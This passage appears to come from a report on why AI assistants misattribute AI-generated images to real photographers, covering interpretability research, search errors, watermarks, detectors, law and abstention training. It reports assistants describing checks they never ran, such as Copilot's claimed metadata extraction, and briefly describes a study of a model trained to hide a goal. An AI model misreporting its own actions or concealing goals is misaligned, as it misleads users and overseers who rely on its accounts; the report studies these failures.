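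The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into many individual signals. Some signals were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. One of the signals for unknown names responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men".

When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" signal, the smaller Gemma model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names and a question about a famous player. It normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but strengthening the "known" signal made it invent an answer. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1.

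Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and signals for familiar names switch that default off. It answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan and declined one about the unknown Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" signals, it answered that Batkin played chess.

The mechanism can also fail without interference, when the model recognises a name but knows little else about the person. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. When asked the same about a less well-known researcher, it said it couldn't confidently name one. The false answer resembles Grok's credit to Rodi Said, since both linked a real person to a real work in that person's field.

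A familiar-looking scene might cause the same kind of misfire. A synthetic picture of a flooded street resembles many real flood photographs, and it may show a recognisable town. If recognising the town or the type of disaster suppresses the model's tendency to decline, the model will answer a question about the photographer even though it has no information about that picture.

No published experiment seems to have tested this idea on synthetic images, but work on real images has tested parts of it. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight vision-language models. They counted a model as recognising the subject of a picture only if it accepted the right name and rejected three wrong ones. They then used a simple classifier to predict recognition from the model's internal state after it had processed the image but before it had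 written anything. The classifier scored 86.7 out of 100 on a measure where random guessing scored 74.5. These models therefore carry an early signal of recognition, but the study did not test whether an unfamiliar scene could trigger it.

False recognition appears to be common. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, gave four reasoning models questions about people, places and things identified only by a picture. In 76.3% of the wrong answers, the model had mistaken the subject for something else, and giving it the right name fixed 84.9% of those errors. In one example, a model mistook an aerial view of Syracuse University for the University of Northern Iowa after noting red-brick buildings, lawns and a domed stadium. A model could identify the campus correctly if it recognised the stadium as the Carrier Dome.

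Vo and colleagues found that models more often failed after recognition, when they lacked the relevant fact. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because accepting the right name in a yes-or-no question is easier than producing it. The models and pictures also differed.

Evidence from text counts against a cruder version of the familiarity hypothesis, that models choose whatever is most famous. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions with two candidate scientists, one right and one wrong. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. For one GPT setting, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. Perhaps models have enough information about famous people to rule them out. If so, a slight resemblance to something a model has only partial information about may be riskier than a strong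 resemblance to something famous, which would also fit Claude's mistake about Karpathy.

Internal signals may be less useful for catching false credits that name real people. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compared a text model's internal state for real and invented names in otherwise identical sentences. "Tesla" produced associations such as "alternating" and "electric", while invented names produced little more than fragments of themselves. A test like this might flag a made-up photographer, but Rodi Said is a real photojournalist, and a model could have many correct associations with his name even if he did not take the picture credited to him.

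### Searching for a description

An assistant with web access can also mistake one scene for another when it searches for a description of the picture. Most of the assistants in the Tow Center's tests appeared to search this way, refining the description as results came in.

When a model describes a picture in a sentence, it loses much of what identifies the picture. If a hundred published photographs fit the description and one is the right picture, a random choice is right 1% of the time. If the picture is synthetic and unpublished, all hundred are wrong. The OpenAI model that mistook a kitchen in Morocco for one in Ukraine had found a photograph that matched its description of the picture.

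An experiment by Min and colleagues suggests why general descriptions work badly. They took questions that a model got right only some of the time, stopped it partway through a failing line of reasoning, and inserted a sentence. Accuracy rose by 13.3 percentage points when the sentence gave a distinctive visual clue, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting, but by only 2.1 points when it described the image in general terms. When the model had already proposed a wrong answer, the clue still raised accuracy by 7.2 points, while the general description did not help. The models were reasoning, not searching, but a search for "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" probably has the same weakness. Even distinctive clues can mislead when the image is AI-generated.

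Errors also compound from one step to the next. Suppose an assistant gets the place right 40% of the time, the date right 40% of the time when the place is right, and the photographer right 30% of the time when both are right. It gets all three right in 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 4.8% of cases. These rates are made up, but they show how an assistant with moderate success at each step could do as badly overall as the assistants the Tow Center tested, which succeeded in 5% of cases.

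A wrong place also leads the assistant to the wrong photographers. An assistant that has settled on Sinjar in August 2014 will look for people who photographed the Yazidis' escape, such as Rodi Said. Each later step can rely on accurate captions and genuine articles that have nothing to do with the picture. For a synthetic image, the search goes wrong as soon as the assistant looks for the place where somebody took it.

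This explanation is easier to test than the previous ones. If search supplies the false name, the assistant's logs should contain a page that mentions it, and the name should usually disappear or change when researchers turn search off. If the same name comes back without search, it more likely came from the model's training. The model may sometimes also draw on its training after a failed search. The online information researcher Mike Caulfield told CJR that when things went badly wrong, the model was "falling back on its general functionality as a linguistic engine".

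### Pressure from the question

Someone who asks "Who took this?" about an AI-generated image assumes that somebody did. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) compare one class of model errors to what psychologists call a semantic illusion. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues apply the term to any confident error that a model can correct when someone rewords the question without adding information.

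A false photographer credit would be a semantic illusion if the same assistant, asked neutrally about the same picture, said the picture was AI-generated. This could happen, since Gemini 3 Flash's rankings in the experiment with consumer and insurance images suggested that it had evidence its verdicts often didn't reflect. If a model can't recognise the image as synthetic under any wording, the false credit has a different cause.

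Wording can change how a model answers even when it has the same information. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 benchmark questions about images without supplying the images. They either didn't mention that the images were missing, or told the model and asked for its best guess. Accuracy was markedly lower when they told it. The researchers suggest that an open request to guess makes a model more conservative, while a question that assumes an image leads it to behave as if it had seen one. A question that assumes a photographer might work the same way, but the experiment measured accuracy, not how often the model declined to answer, so it supports this idea only indirectly.

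Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, adds that vague or conflicting prompts can make invented answers more likely. Many questions about pictures are vague or conflicting. For example, a user who asks "Is this real and where is it from?" is asking whether the picture is real while also assuming that there is a place to name.

A challenge can prompt another invention for a related reason. "That's wrong" rules out one answer but provides no evidence for another, and the user still seems to want a place or a name. The model's next most probable answer may be a different place, as when Gemini kept assigning the Minab graves to new locations. Even without a challenge, a model can make a new guess each time it is asked for a fact it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and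 it gave three different wrong dates.

Researchers could separate these effects by following the first answer with "That's wrong", with a neutral repeat of the question, or with a reminder that "I don't know" is acceptable. If the model gave a new location only after "That's wrong", the challenge would be responsible. If it gave one as often after the neutral repeat, it was probably making a fresh guess each time.

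### Why a model reports checks it never ran

Some false answers also describe steps the model never took, such as the metadata extraction and image searches in Copilot's "John Smith" report. A model generates a description of its method the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process automatically checks the description against what the model did.

Anthropic observed this in simple arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, Claude ran two processes at once, one estimating the total and the other working out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

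Claude's account of how it solved a harder problem was less accurate. When the researchers asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they could find no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote intermediate steps that led to that answer.

A model could produce provenance reports in the same way. Published fact-checks often list a reverse image search, a metadata check and a comparison with satellite pictures. A model that has learned this format may list the same checks because they usually accompany a verdict. If a user asks "This is from Reuters, right?", the model might then list checks that support Reuters, much as the hint about the cosine led to steps that fit it. No study appears to have tested either possibility on image checks.

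The comparison with arithmetic is limited because a call to a search tool normally leaves a record in the conversation, and the company can easily confirm from its logs when no call was made. The model has no written record of how its network added two numbers, so it can hardly be expected to describe the process accurately. A false claim to have used TinEye is therefore less excusable than a false claim to have carried the 1 when adding, and much easier to detect.

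Detailed reasons are poor evidence that a model examined the picture. Asadi and colleagues compared models' reasoning about images they had received with their reasoning about images that were missing, and found no noticeable difference in the visual descriptions. An assistant's remarks about uniforms, shadows or camera angle may be just as convincing when they had no influence on its conclusion.

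### Lie, bullshit or confabulation

CJR wrote that on several occasions models "blatantly lied" about the steps they had taken. Lying, in the usual sense, means saying something one believes is false in order to deceive. Shao argues that AI systems have neither the belief nor the intent, and therefore distinguishes their errors from deliberate disinformation. CJR's examples show only that the models' reports were false.

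*AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an opinion article in Scientific American, argues that "bullshit" is a better word than "hallucination" for chatbots' false statements. It uses the word in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, in which a bullshitter doesn't care whether what they say is true. "Hallucination" suggests that a normally reliable sense has failed, as when Macbeth sees a dagger in the air. On this view, a chatbot is designed only to produce convincing text, so its output is bullshit even when it is right. The article also warns that treating the program as an agent could shift blame away from its makers and users.

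The concern about blame is reasonable, but the argument goes too far in claiming there is little reason to connect a chatbot's output to any internal representation of the world. The experiments with Gemma and Claude found internal signals that partly track whether the model knows something, and changing those signals changed whether it answered. The signals were unreliable, but they show that the models were not wholly indifferent to what they knew. "Bullshit" better describes the missing cosine calculation, and Anthropic uses the word for that case.

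"Confabulation" comes from medicine, where it describes false accounts that patients give to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive. The term fits a model that never learned a real photograph's credit better than it fits one describing a synthetic image, which has no photographer to credit. Anthropic uses "confabulate" for when a familiar name wrongly switches off the model's tendency to decline to answer.

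Kim and colleagues use "hallucination" more narrowly, for a confident error that no rewording of the prompt can correct. They found that about ten rewordings were usually enough to classify an error. If a model confidently names a photographer but answers "I'm not sure" to one rewording, and never gets the answer right, their scheme classifies the case as expressed uncertainty rather than as a hallucination, although the user who received the name would call it one.

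Other researchers avoid the question of cause. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses "hallucination" for any untrue answer that a model generates confidently. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred the term "fabrication".

The words make different predictions, so experiments could help to choose between them.

| Word | What it implies about a false photographer credit | Result that would support it |
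|---|---|---|
| Lie | The model represents the credit as false and gives it in order to mislead | An internal signal marks the credit as false, and the model gives it more often when deception serves a goal |
| Bullshit | Whether the credit is true makes no difference to the answer | Changing the model's signals for known and unknown facts doesn't change whether it names someone |
| Confabulation | The model lacks the information and fills the gap | No rewording produces the right answer, or a "known" signal is active when the model has no relevant knowledge |
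| Semantic illusion | The model has the information but the question leads it astray | A neutral rewording produces the right answer |

The first result is possible. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal. The model tended not to reveal the goal when asked, but the researchers found internal signals for it.

Finding a clue inside a model that an image is synthetic would not be enough to show that the model lied about it. Some image encoders place synthetic pictures close to the phrase "AI generated", but an assistant with that information could still name a photographer because the information never affected its answer. Researchers would have to change the signal and see whether the credit changed too, as Ferrando and colleagues did with the signals for unknown names. Nobody appears to have done this for a false credit.

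## Giving the assistant evidence of origin

If an assistant guesses because it has no evidence of an image's origin, its makers can supply some through hidden watermarks, Content Credentials, detectors that look for traces of a generator in the pixels, and reverse image search. None of these tools can establish the origin of every picture. A fake news photograph from January 2026 shows what several of them can do and where they fail.

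### The fake picture of Maduro's arrest

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in a raid on Caracas. An image soon spread of him beside an aircraft, held by people in military fatigues, one with "DEA" on the chest. *'Never expected this': Creator of viral AI Maduro image comes forward* (The Star, 2026) reports an AFP interview in which the image's maker, an X user who goes by Ian Weber, described how he made it. He gave Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro a two-sentence prompt asking for a grainy photo of American forces detaining Maduro. He then cropped out Gemini's visible mark and posted the result within 20 minutes of Donald Trump's announcement of the raid.

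Weber watched people ask Grok to verify the picture, and in some cases Grok replied that it was authentic. Gemini gave fact-checkers a better answer because Google had connected it to a detector for the SynthID watermark. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report in the Euronews article *How an information vacuum about Maduro's capture was filled with deepfakes* that Gemini found Google AI had generated or edited "most or all" of the image. The check worked because Weber happened to have used a Google product. It would have found nothing if he had used a generator that doesn't add SynthID, so the result doesn't show that Gemini is better than Grok at recognising synthetic images by sight.

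Cropping had removed the visible mark but not the hidden one, though the hidden mark didn't survive in every copy. Full Fact ran several versions through Google's reverse image search, which labelled only some of them "made with Google AI". Full Fact suggested that people might have cropped, filtered, screenshotted or photographed the others. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Full Fact that significant editing can damage or remove the watermark.

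The European Broadcasting Union's verification network had similar trouble. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* describes the most widely shared early version of the image, which looks like a photograph of a television screen with a news ticker at the bottom. The fact-checkers tested a clearer copy, and the detector found the watermark only in small areas. Somebody had added a date stamp and grain to the picture, which may have weakened the signal.

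The result therefore depended on which copy somebody tested. PolitiFact looked for uncropped versions before it asked Gemini, and EBU Spotlight's *Dispatch* recommends finding a cleaner copy whenever a check is inconclusive. An assistant could do this automatically by running a reverse image search and checking the best copies it finds as well as the user's file. Nobody appears to have measured how much this would help.

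Maduro was captured, but the picture of his capture was fake. An assistant that took the watermark as proof that he had not been arrested would have replaced one false statement with another.

### How a hidden watermark works

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's watermarking system. One neural network, the encoder, makes slight changes to a finished image, and another, the decoder, checks for those changes later. The encoder doesn't depend on how the image was generated, so other companies can use it with their own generators. The decoder gives a score for whether the watermark is present and separately reads a message hidden in it. This message can be used to distinguish between the companies that use the watermark, and is 136 bits long in SynthID-O, the version for outside partners.

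Reading a watermark's message is harder than detecting the watermark. If the message had no redundancy and the decoder read each bit correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all 136 bits right only $0.99^{136} \approx 25\%$ of the time. A detector may therefore find a watermark with high confidence but fail to read its message.

To decide whether a score is high enough, Gowal and colleagues compare it with the scores of $n$ images that are known to have no watermark. If $h$ of those score at least as high as the new image, then

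$$\rho_0 = \frac{1 + h}{n + 1}.$$

With 9,999 comparison images, of which four score at least as high as the new one, $\rho_0$ is 5/10,000, or 0.0005. A system that reports a watermark only when $\rho_0$ is at most 0.001 will wrongly report one for at most 0.1% of unmarked images, provided that they resemble the comparison images. A second comparison, with images known to have the watermark, shows whether the score is too low for a marked image. When the score doesn't clearly fit either group, the system can abstain, and an assistant that reports this as "no watermark" discards useful information.

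Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs after applying 30 kinds of edit, such as compression, filters and added text. With the threshold set for a 0.1% false-positive rate, the detector found 99.98% of the watermarks when the strength of each edit was random and 99.72% when it was at its most severe. It did worst on combinations of severe edits, finding 98.06%. The best competing system found 83.37% of its watermarks under the most severe edits.

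Google ran these tests itself on one version, and the unlabelled Maduro copies show that results can be worse in practice. The two findings are compatible because the tests covered edits of limited strength that left the picture's content and quality reasonably intact, while a viral image may be cropped, filtered and reposted many times.

### What a watermark proves

A SynthID watermark can mean that AI made the whole picture or only edited it, so an assistant that finds one shouldn't conclude that nobody took the picture. If somebody asks Gemini to remove a lamppost from an agency photograph, the result may carry the watermark, but there is still a photographer to credit.

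A watermark in only one corner of an image suggests a local edit, but later editing can also erase the watermark from parts of a fully synthetic image. That may have happened to the copy of the Maduro picture in which the detector found only small marked areas.

People can also attack a watermark deliberately. Wu and colleagues cite MarkNull, which was presented at a security conference in August 2026 and can strip watermarks from AI-generated images. Somebody could also forge a watermark on an incriminating photograph so that people dismiss it as synthetic. Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible and that they aim to make attacks difficult and expensive.

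A company could defend against forgery by keeping its own record of the images it generates. Gowal and colleagues explored storing a compact numerical fingerprint of each image and comparing later uploads with it. A chatbot could then identify its company's images even though the model itself has no record of them. But false matches increase with the number of stored images. SynthID has marked more than ten billion images and video frames. If a picture had a one-in-100-million chance of falsely matching each stored item, a search of ten billion would produce about 100 false matches. The researchers therefore suggest storing fingerprints for a limited time and requiring an image to pass both the fingerprint and watermark checks.

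### Why a missing watermark does not prove a camera

Many generators add no watermark, and editing can destroy one that was there. Let $s$ be the share of images that are synthetic and $m$ the share of those with a readable watermark. If no camera photograph has a watermark, the probability that an unmarked image is synthetic is

$$P(\text{synthetic} \mid \text{no mark}) = \frac{s(1-m)}{1-sm}.$$

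Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 images, 300 of them synthetic, and 40% of the synthetic images have a readable watermark. The detector finds those 120 and leaves 880 unmarked, of which 700 are photographs and 180 are synthetic. An unmarked image therefore has about a 20% chance (180/880) of being synthetic. The chance was 30% before the check, so finding no watermark reduces it by only about a third.

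These numbers are made up, and the real ones could be less favourable because people often ask about pictures they already doubt. If 70% of the images were synthetic and everything else stayed the same, an unmarked image would still be synthetic 58% of the time. People who want to deceive can also choose a generator that adds no watermark, so $m$ may be lowest for the images that do the most harm.

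A positive result is much stronger evidence. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would wrongly find a watermark in about one of the 880 unmarked images, compared with 120 correct results, so fewer than 1% of its positive results would be wrong. But that share depends on how common watermarks are. If only one image in a thousand had one, as might happen if a company scanned ordinary holiday photographs, about half of the positive results would be false.

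### Content Credentials

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company now puts both Content Credentials and a watermark in its images because the credentials carry more detail and the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot.

A credential can also help show where a real photograph came from, which a SynthID watermark can't do. OpenAI notes that camera manufacturers and news organisations are adopting the same standard. If an agency signed its pictures and the signature survived, an assistant could read a credit that the agency had vouched for.

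Even a valid credential covers only what its signer recorded. A camera that signs its pictures would also sign a photograph of a screen showing a synthetic image. The credential would correctly record that a camera took the picture, but an assistant might wrongly conclude that the scene on the screen was real.

A missing credential is even weaker evidence than a missing watermark, because ordinary sharing often removes metadata. The fact-checks of the Maduro picture that explain how it was identified as AI-generated rely on SynthID and don't mention Content Credentials. By the time anyone tested the image, people had cropped it, edited it and shared it on several platforms.

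### Detectors that judge the pixels

Commercial AI detectors look for patterns that distinguish synthetic images from photographs, and usually report a probability. They don't need a watermark or metadata, so they can examine images from generators that add no marks, but this approach is also more likely to wrongly flag a real photograph as synthetic.

NewsGuard tested five AI image detection tools in late April and early May 2026 on 15 authentic pictures related to the US–Iran war, all from credible sources such as Reuters, the AP and *The New York Times*. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) reports that the tools called real pictures AI-generated in 10 of 75 verdicts (13.33%). The analysts also used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to make two altered versions of each picture. One had better lighting and a blurred background, and the other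 changed the picture's meaning, for example by showing a missile hitting a ship.

| Detector | Real pictures called AI-generated | Lightly edited pictures called AI-generated | Heavily altered pictures called AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 40% | 93% | 80% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% | 80% | 93% |
| AI or Not | 7% | 87% | 100% |
| Hive | 0% | 27% | 73% |
| Sightengine | 0% | 27% | 33% |

(For Hive's last figure, the article also says that the tool detected nine of the 15 altered pictures, which would be 60%.)

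The two tools that never rejected a real picture also missed the most serious alterations. This could reflect where each company sets its threshold, or what it counts as AI-generated. Sightengine's founder said its basic model looks for images that are fully generated or heavily edited, while ScamAI's co-founder said its model classifies any trace of an AI filter as manipulation. The label "AI-generated" alone wouldn't show an assistant which definition the tool had used.

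The sample is too small to rank the tools with much confidence. A detector that wrongly rejected 18% of real photographs would have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on 15 of them. The audit also included no images that AI had generated from scratch, so it doesn't show how well these tools detect pictures like the fake Maduro arrest.

An assistant that relied on such tools could still often mislabel real photographs as AI-generated. If a detector correctly flagged 80% of synthetic images and wrongly flagged 13.33% of real ones, then among 1,000 images, 300 of them synthetic, it would flag 240 synthetic images and about 93 real photographs. About 28% of the flagged images would be real, compared with fewer than 1% for the watermark check in the earlier example.

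An assistant that trusted those verdicts might tell users that a picture was AI-generated when a photojournalist had risked their life to take it. War photographs may be especially prone to this error. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that compression, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can cause false results, and that news images from conflict zones often have several of these qualities.

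Asking several detectors doesn't necessarily help. At least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of NewsGuard's 45 images. CBS News' *Altered and misleading images proliferate on social media after Maduro's capture* reports that two detectors also gave inconsistent results for another picture supposedly showing Maduro in an aircraft with US soldiers. CBS couldn't confirm whether the picture was real. An assistant has good reason to abstain when detectors disagree.

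A verdict that AI made an image doesn't identify the generator, but some newer methods try to do that. Zhao, Kerner and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation*, developed one for generators that build an image from a fixed list of vectors, called a codebook. They trained a network to work backwards from a picture to the vectors that might have produced it. If $f$ is the recovered set of vectors and $f_Z$ is the same set after replacing each vector with the nearest one in the codebook, the main signal is the distance

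$$L = \lVert f - f_Z \rVert.$$

In a toy version where the codebook contains only 0, 1 and 2, a recovered value of 1.02 is 0.02 from the nearest entry, which suggests that this generator made the image. A value of 1.4 is 0.4 away, which suggests that it didn't.

The method detected nearly 100% of images from several such generators while wrongly flagging 1% of other images. It can be used on images already circulating without a watermark, but the tester needs access to the generator's internal components, which is realistic for open models and for a company checking its own. Each generator also needs a separate test, so false matches accumulate. With 20 generators and independent 1% error rates, about 18% of real photographs would match at least one. Heavily edited copies are harder to identify, although most remained detectable in the researchers' tests.

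### What reverse image search can confirm

Reverse image search is the most useful of these tools for photographer credits because it can find the page where an agency or newspaper published the picture. If the pictures match and the caption names a photographer, the assistant can give that name and link to the page as its source.

The date of a matching image can disprove a false story even when the search doesn't reveal the photographer. After Maduro's capture, people shared a picture of a soldier posing with a man who had a bag over his head, and said the man was Maduro. According to an AFP report on eNCA, a South African news channel, press reports from 2003 identified him as Saddam Hussein. Because the picture was already published in 2003, it can't show an arrest in 2026.

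Dates also exposed a video generated from the fake Maduro picture. It showed him leaving an aircraft, but CBS found that it was posted about 12 hours before the network reported a person in shackles getting off the plane. An assistant could notice this kind of contradiction without forensic tools by checking when each page or post appeared.

A newly generated image has no earlier publication. In the first minutes after Weber's post, a search could have returned at most that post. Soon afterwards, it could have returned hundreds of copies with a false caption. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report that several online media outlets and the official account of the Portuguese party Chega presented the picture as real. An assistant that treated these pages as independent confirmation would have counted the same mistake several times.

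A search result can even include what looks like a photographer credit. Euronews's fact-check prints "Copyright @TommyShelby_30" under the Maduro picture, although the article says it is AI-generated. An assistant that extracted only the credit could name that X account as the photographer.

False captions can also return after fact-checkers have corrected them. Annie Lab (2026), a Hong Kong fact-checking project, reported that several Taiwanese news outlets published an AI-generated image of Maduro in a solitary cell in March 2026. The Colombian fact-checkers Colombia Check had examined the image in January. Someone who searched for it in March could have found both the correction and new articles that presented the image as real, and an assistant that prioritized the newest pages might have relied on the false articles.

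Fact-checkers did eventually find the origin of the arrest picture. The earliest version Full Fact could find came from an X account that said it had made the image with AI, and PolitiFact found a 5 January post in which Weber said the same. Weber told AFP he had left the original online so that fact-checkers could still trace it. An assistant that found these posts could have named Weber, but it should have called him the person who generated the image, not its photographer.

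An empty result still proves little. An assistant that ignores this could call real news pictures AI-generated after a failed search, as the chatbots in the Tow Center's audit did.

### What the assistants can read

As of early December 2026, Gemini is the only major assistant for which there is good public evidence of provenance checks during a conversation. It read metadata in the Brennan Center's follow-up tests and can look for SynthID, though only in content from Google's tools.

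On 7 October, Google launched a separate site with wider coverage, which can identify content from Google AI and from "industry partners" (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The partners include OpenAI and Nvidia (Voss, 2026, *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content*), and Apple's models should follow "soon" (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*). Someone checking a ChatGPT image may therefore get a better answer from Google's site than from a chatbot.

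OpenAI's check is also separate from its chatbot. OpenAI describes a web page where people can upload a file, and an API that lets developers add the same check to their own products. Both look only for signals from OpenAI's tools. OpenAI doesn't say in its documentation that ChatGPT runs this check when a user asks about a picture, so ChatGPT may fail to recognise an image that the checker would identify.

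The models behind ChatGPT and Claude don't receive image metadata, and there seems to be no public evidence that Claude can detect SynthID. It is unclear whether Grok or Copilot can read any of these signals. Grok's answers about the Maduro picture suggest that it couldn't detect SynthID in January, or at least that it didn't always try. Copilot falsely claimed to have extracted metadata from a screenshot, so its own description of its abilities isn't reliable evidence.

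The remaining obstacles are probably not mainly technical. OpenAI has opened its checker to developers, and Wu and colleagues note that Google has released Credentio, an open-source library for reading Content Credentials. An assistant's maker could connect several such tools and run them whenever a user asks where a picture came from. The assistant would have to state which tools had run, because otherwise the user couldn't tell whether it had found no watermark or hadn't checked for one.

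### What the law requires

New laws should make synthetic images easier to identify, mainly by requiring companies to mark them. In the European Union, the transparency obligations in Article 50 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Wu and colleagues, systems already on the market by then had until 2 December, which has now passed, to add machine-readable marks to their output. The European Commission also published a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling in June and guidelines in July.

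California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on the same day in August, requires marking and free detection tools. But a company can offer a detection tool without connecting it to a chatbot, and most chatbots in the Brennan Center's follow-up didn't check for the new labels.

Neither Wu and colleagues' survey of the European rules nor the Brennan Center's account of the Californian law mentions a duty for assistants to look for marks in images that users upload. If there is no such duty, a company could mark every image it generates and still run a chatbot that ignores the marks. People who ask a chatbot about a picture would then lose much of the benefit of marking.

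Marking laws are also hard to enforce against people who run open-weight generators on their own computers. The legal duties may still apply to them, but no hosting company adds the mark or stops them from disabling it. Even if the new rules doubled the share of synthetic images with a readable watermark from 40% to 80%, about 8% of unmarked images in the earlier example would still be synthetic.

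A label also doesn't make a false claim true. Wu and colleagues describe a case in which Chinese authorities detained someone for publishing a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, even though the post was labelled as AI-generated. An assistant that read the label could correctly say that AI had made the video, but it would need other evidence to say whether the bridge had fallen.

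## Changing what the assistant says when evidence is missing

Often every check finds nothing and the assistant still has to answer. Developers can influence that answer by training the model differently, prompting it to look for evidence, or using software to restrict what it may claim. Most of the evidence for training comes from text questions, prompting has been tested informally, and software restrictions are still largely a proposal.

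### Training a model to abstain

In one common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question and a grader scores them. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Whether "I can't tell" becomes more likely therefore depends on the scoring rule.

Suppose a model answers a question about a real photograph ten times. One answer names the right photographer, eight name wrong ones, and one abstains. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, the average is 0.1. The abstention and the wrong names are all 0.1 below average, so training discourages them equally. If a wrong name scores −1 instead, the average drops to −0.7. The abstention is then 0.7 above average and becomes more likely, while the wrong names are 0.3 below average.

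The penalty matters even more for a synthetic image. Suppose nine answers name a photographer and one abstains. Without a penalty, all ten score 0, so no answer beats the average and the model learns nothing from the example. With the penalty, the abstention scores 0.9 above average. Adding synthetic images to the training questions would therefore discourage invented photographers only if the grader also penalised wrong names or rewarded the answer that nobody took the picture.

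This kind of training can make a model abstain too often. A model that rarely names the right photographer scores best by always abstaining, so the training set also needs real photographs with credits that the model can find. If the model never abstains to begin with, the training has no abstentions to reinforce, and developers would first have to show it examples.

OpenAI's 2025 article *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by right answers alone would put the older model first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding abstention.

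For images, Li and colleagues found that training on questions with false premises helped considerably. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* addresses questions paired with a blank or wrong image. A model could learn to decline in those cases and still name a photographer for a convincing synthetic news picture. Nobody seems to have published a test of abstention training on photographer credits for synthetic images.

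### How much leading models guess

Current models differ widely in how often they guess on text questions. A benchmark from an independent testing firm, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, measures this with a "hallucination rate":

$$H = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

The rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a November rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and the Google models at high effort.

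A rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are false. The firm also publishes an overall score, which appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With that score, the October results convert into shares of all questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% |
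| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% |

Argon gave the fewest wrong answers but also the fewest right ones. Claude Opus 5.5 gave about eight times as many wrong answers and still scored slightly higher (48 against 46), because the score weights wrong and right answers equally. This gives wrong answers too little weight for photographer credits, where a false name does more harm than a blank.

A model can guess less without giving fewer right answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's guessing rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. Google's models show a similar drop. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported a rate 38 points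 lower for its successor. These figures don't show which changes in training were responsible.

The rates also depend on the questions. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon. A month later, on an updated version of the benchmark, Argon's rate was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's went from 51% to 50%. A small gap between two models therefore means little, but the gap between 4% and 59% is too large to dismiss this way.

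Grading has also begun to change. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm's main index now gives accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. If a model gets half the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 10%, one more guess raises its score only if the guess has a better than roughly 53% chance of being right. So guessing a photographer's name with a 5% chance of being right would lower the score.

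The benchmark uses factual questions that an AI system wrote from academic and industry sources. They cover six areas, including law, health and software engineering, but do not test image provenance. A low rate suggests that a model often recognises gaps in its factual knowledge. However, Argon could still mistake a synthetic flood picture for a photograph it knows and fail to recognise that it lacks information about the picture.

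### Asking for evidence for and against

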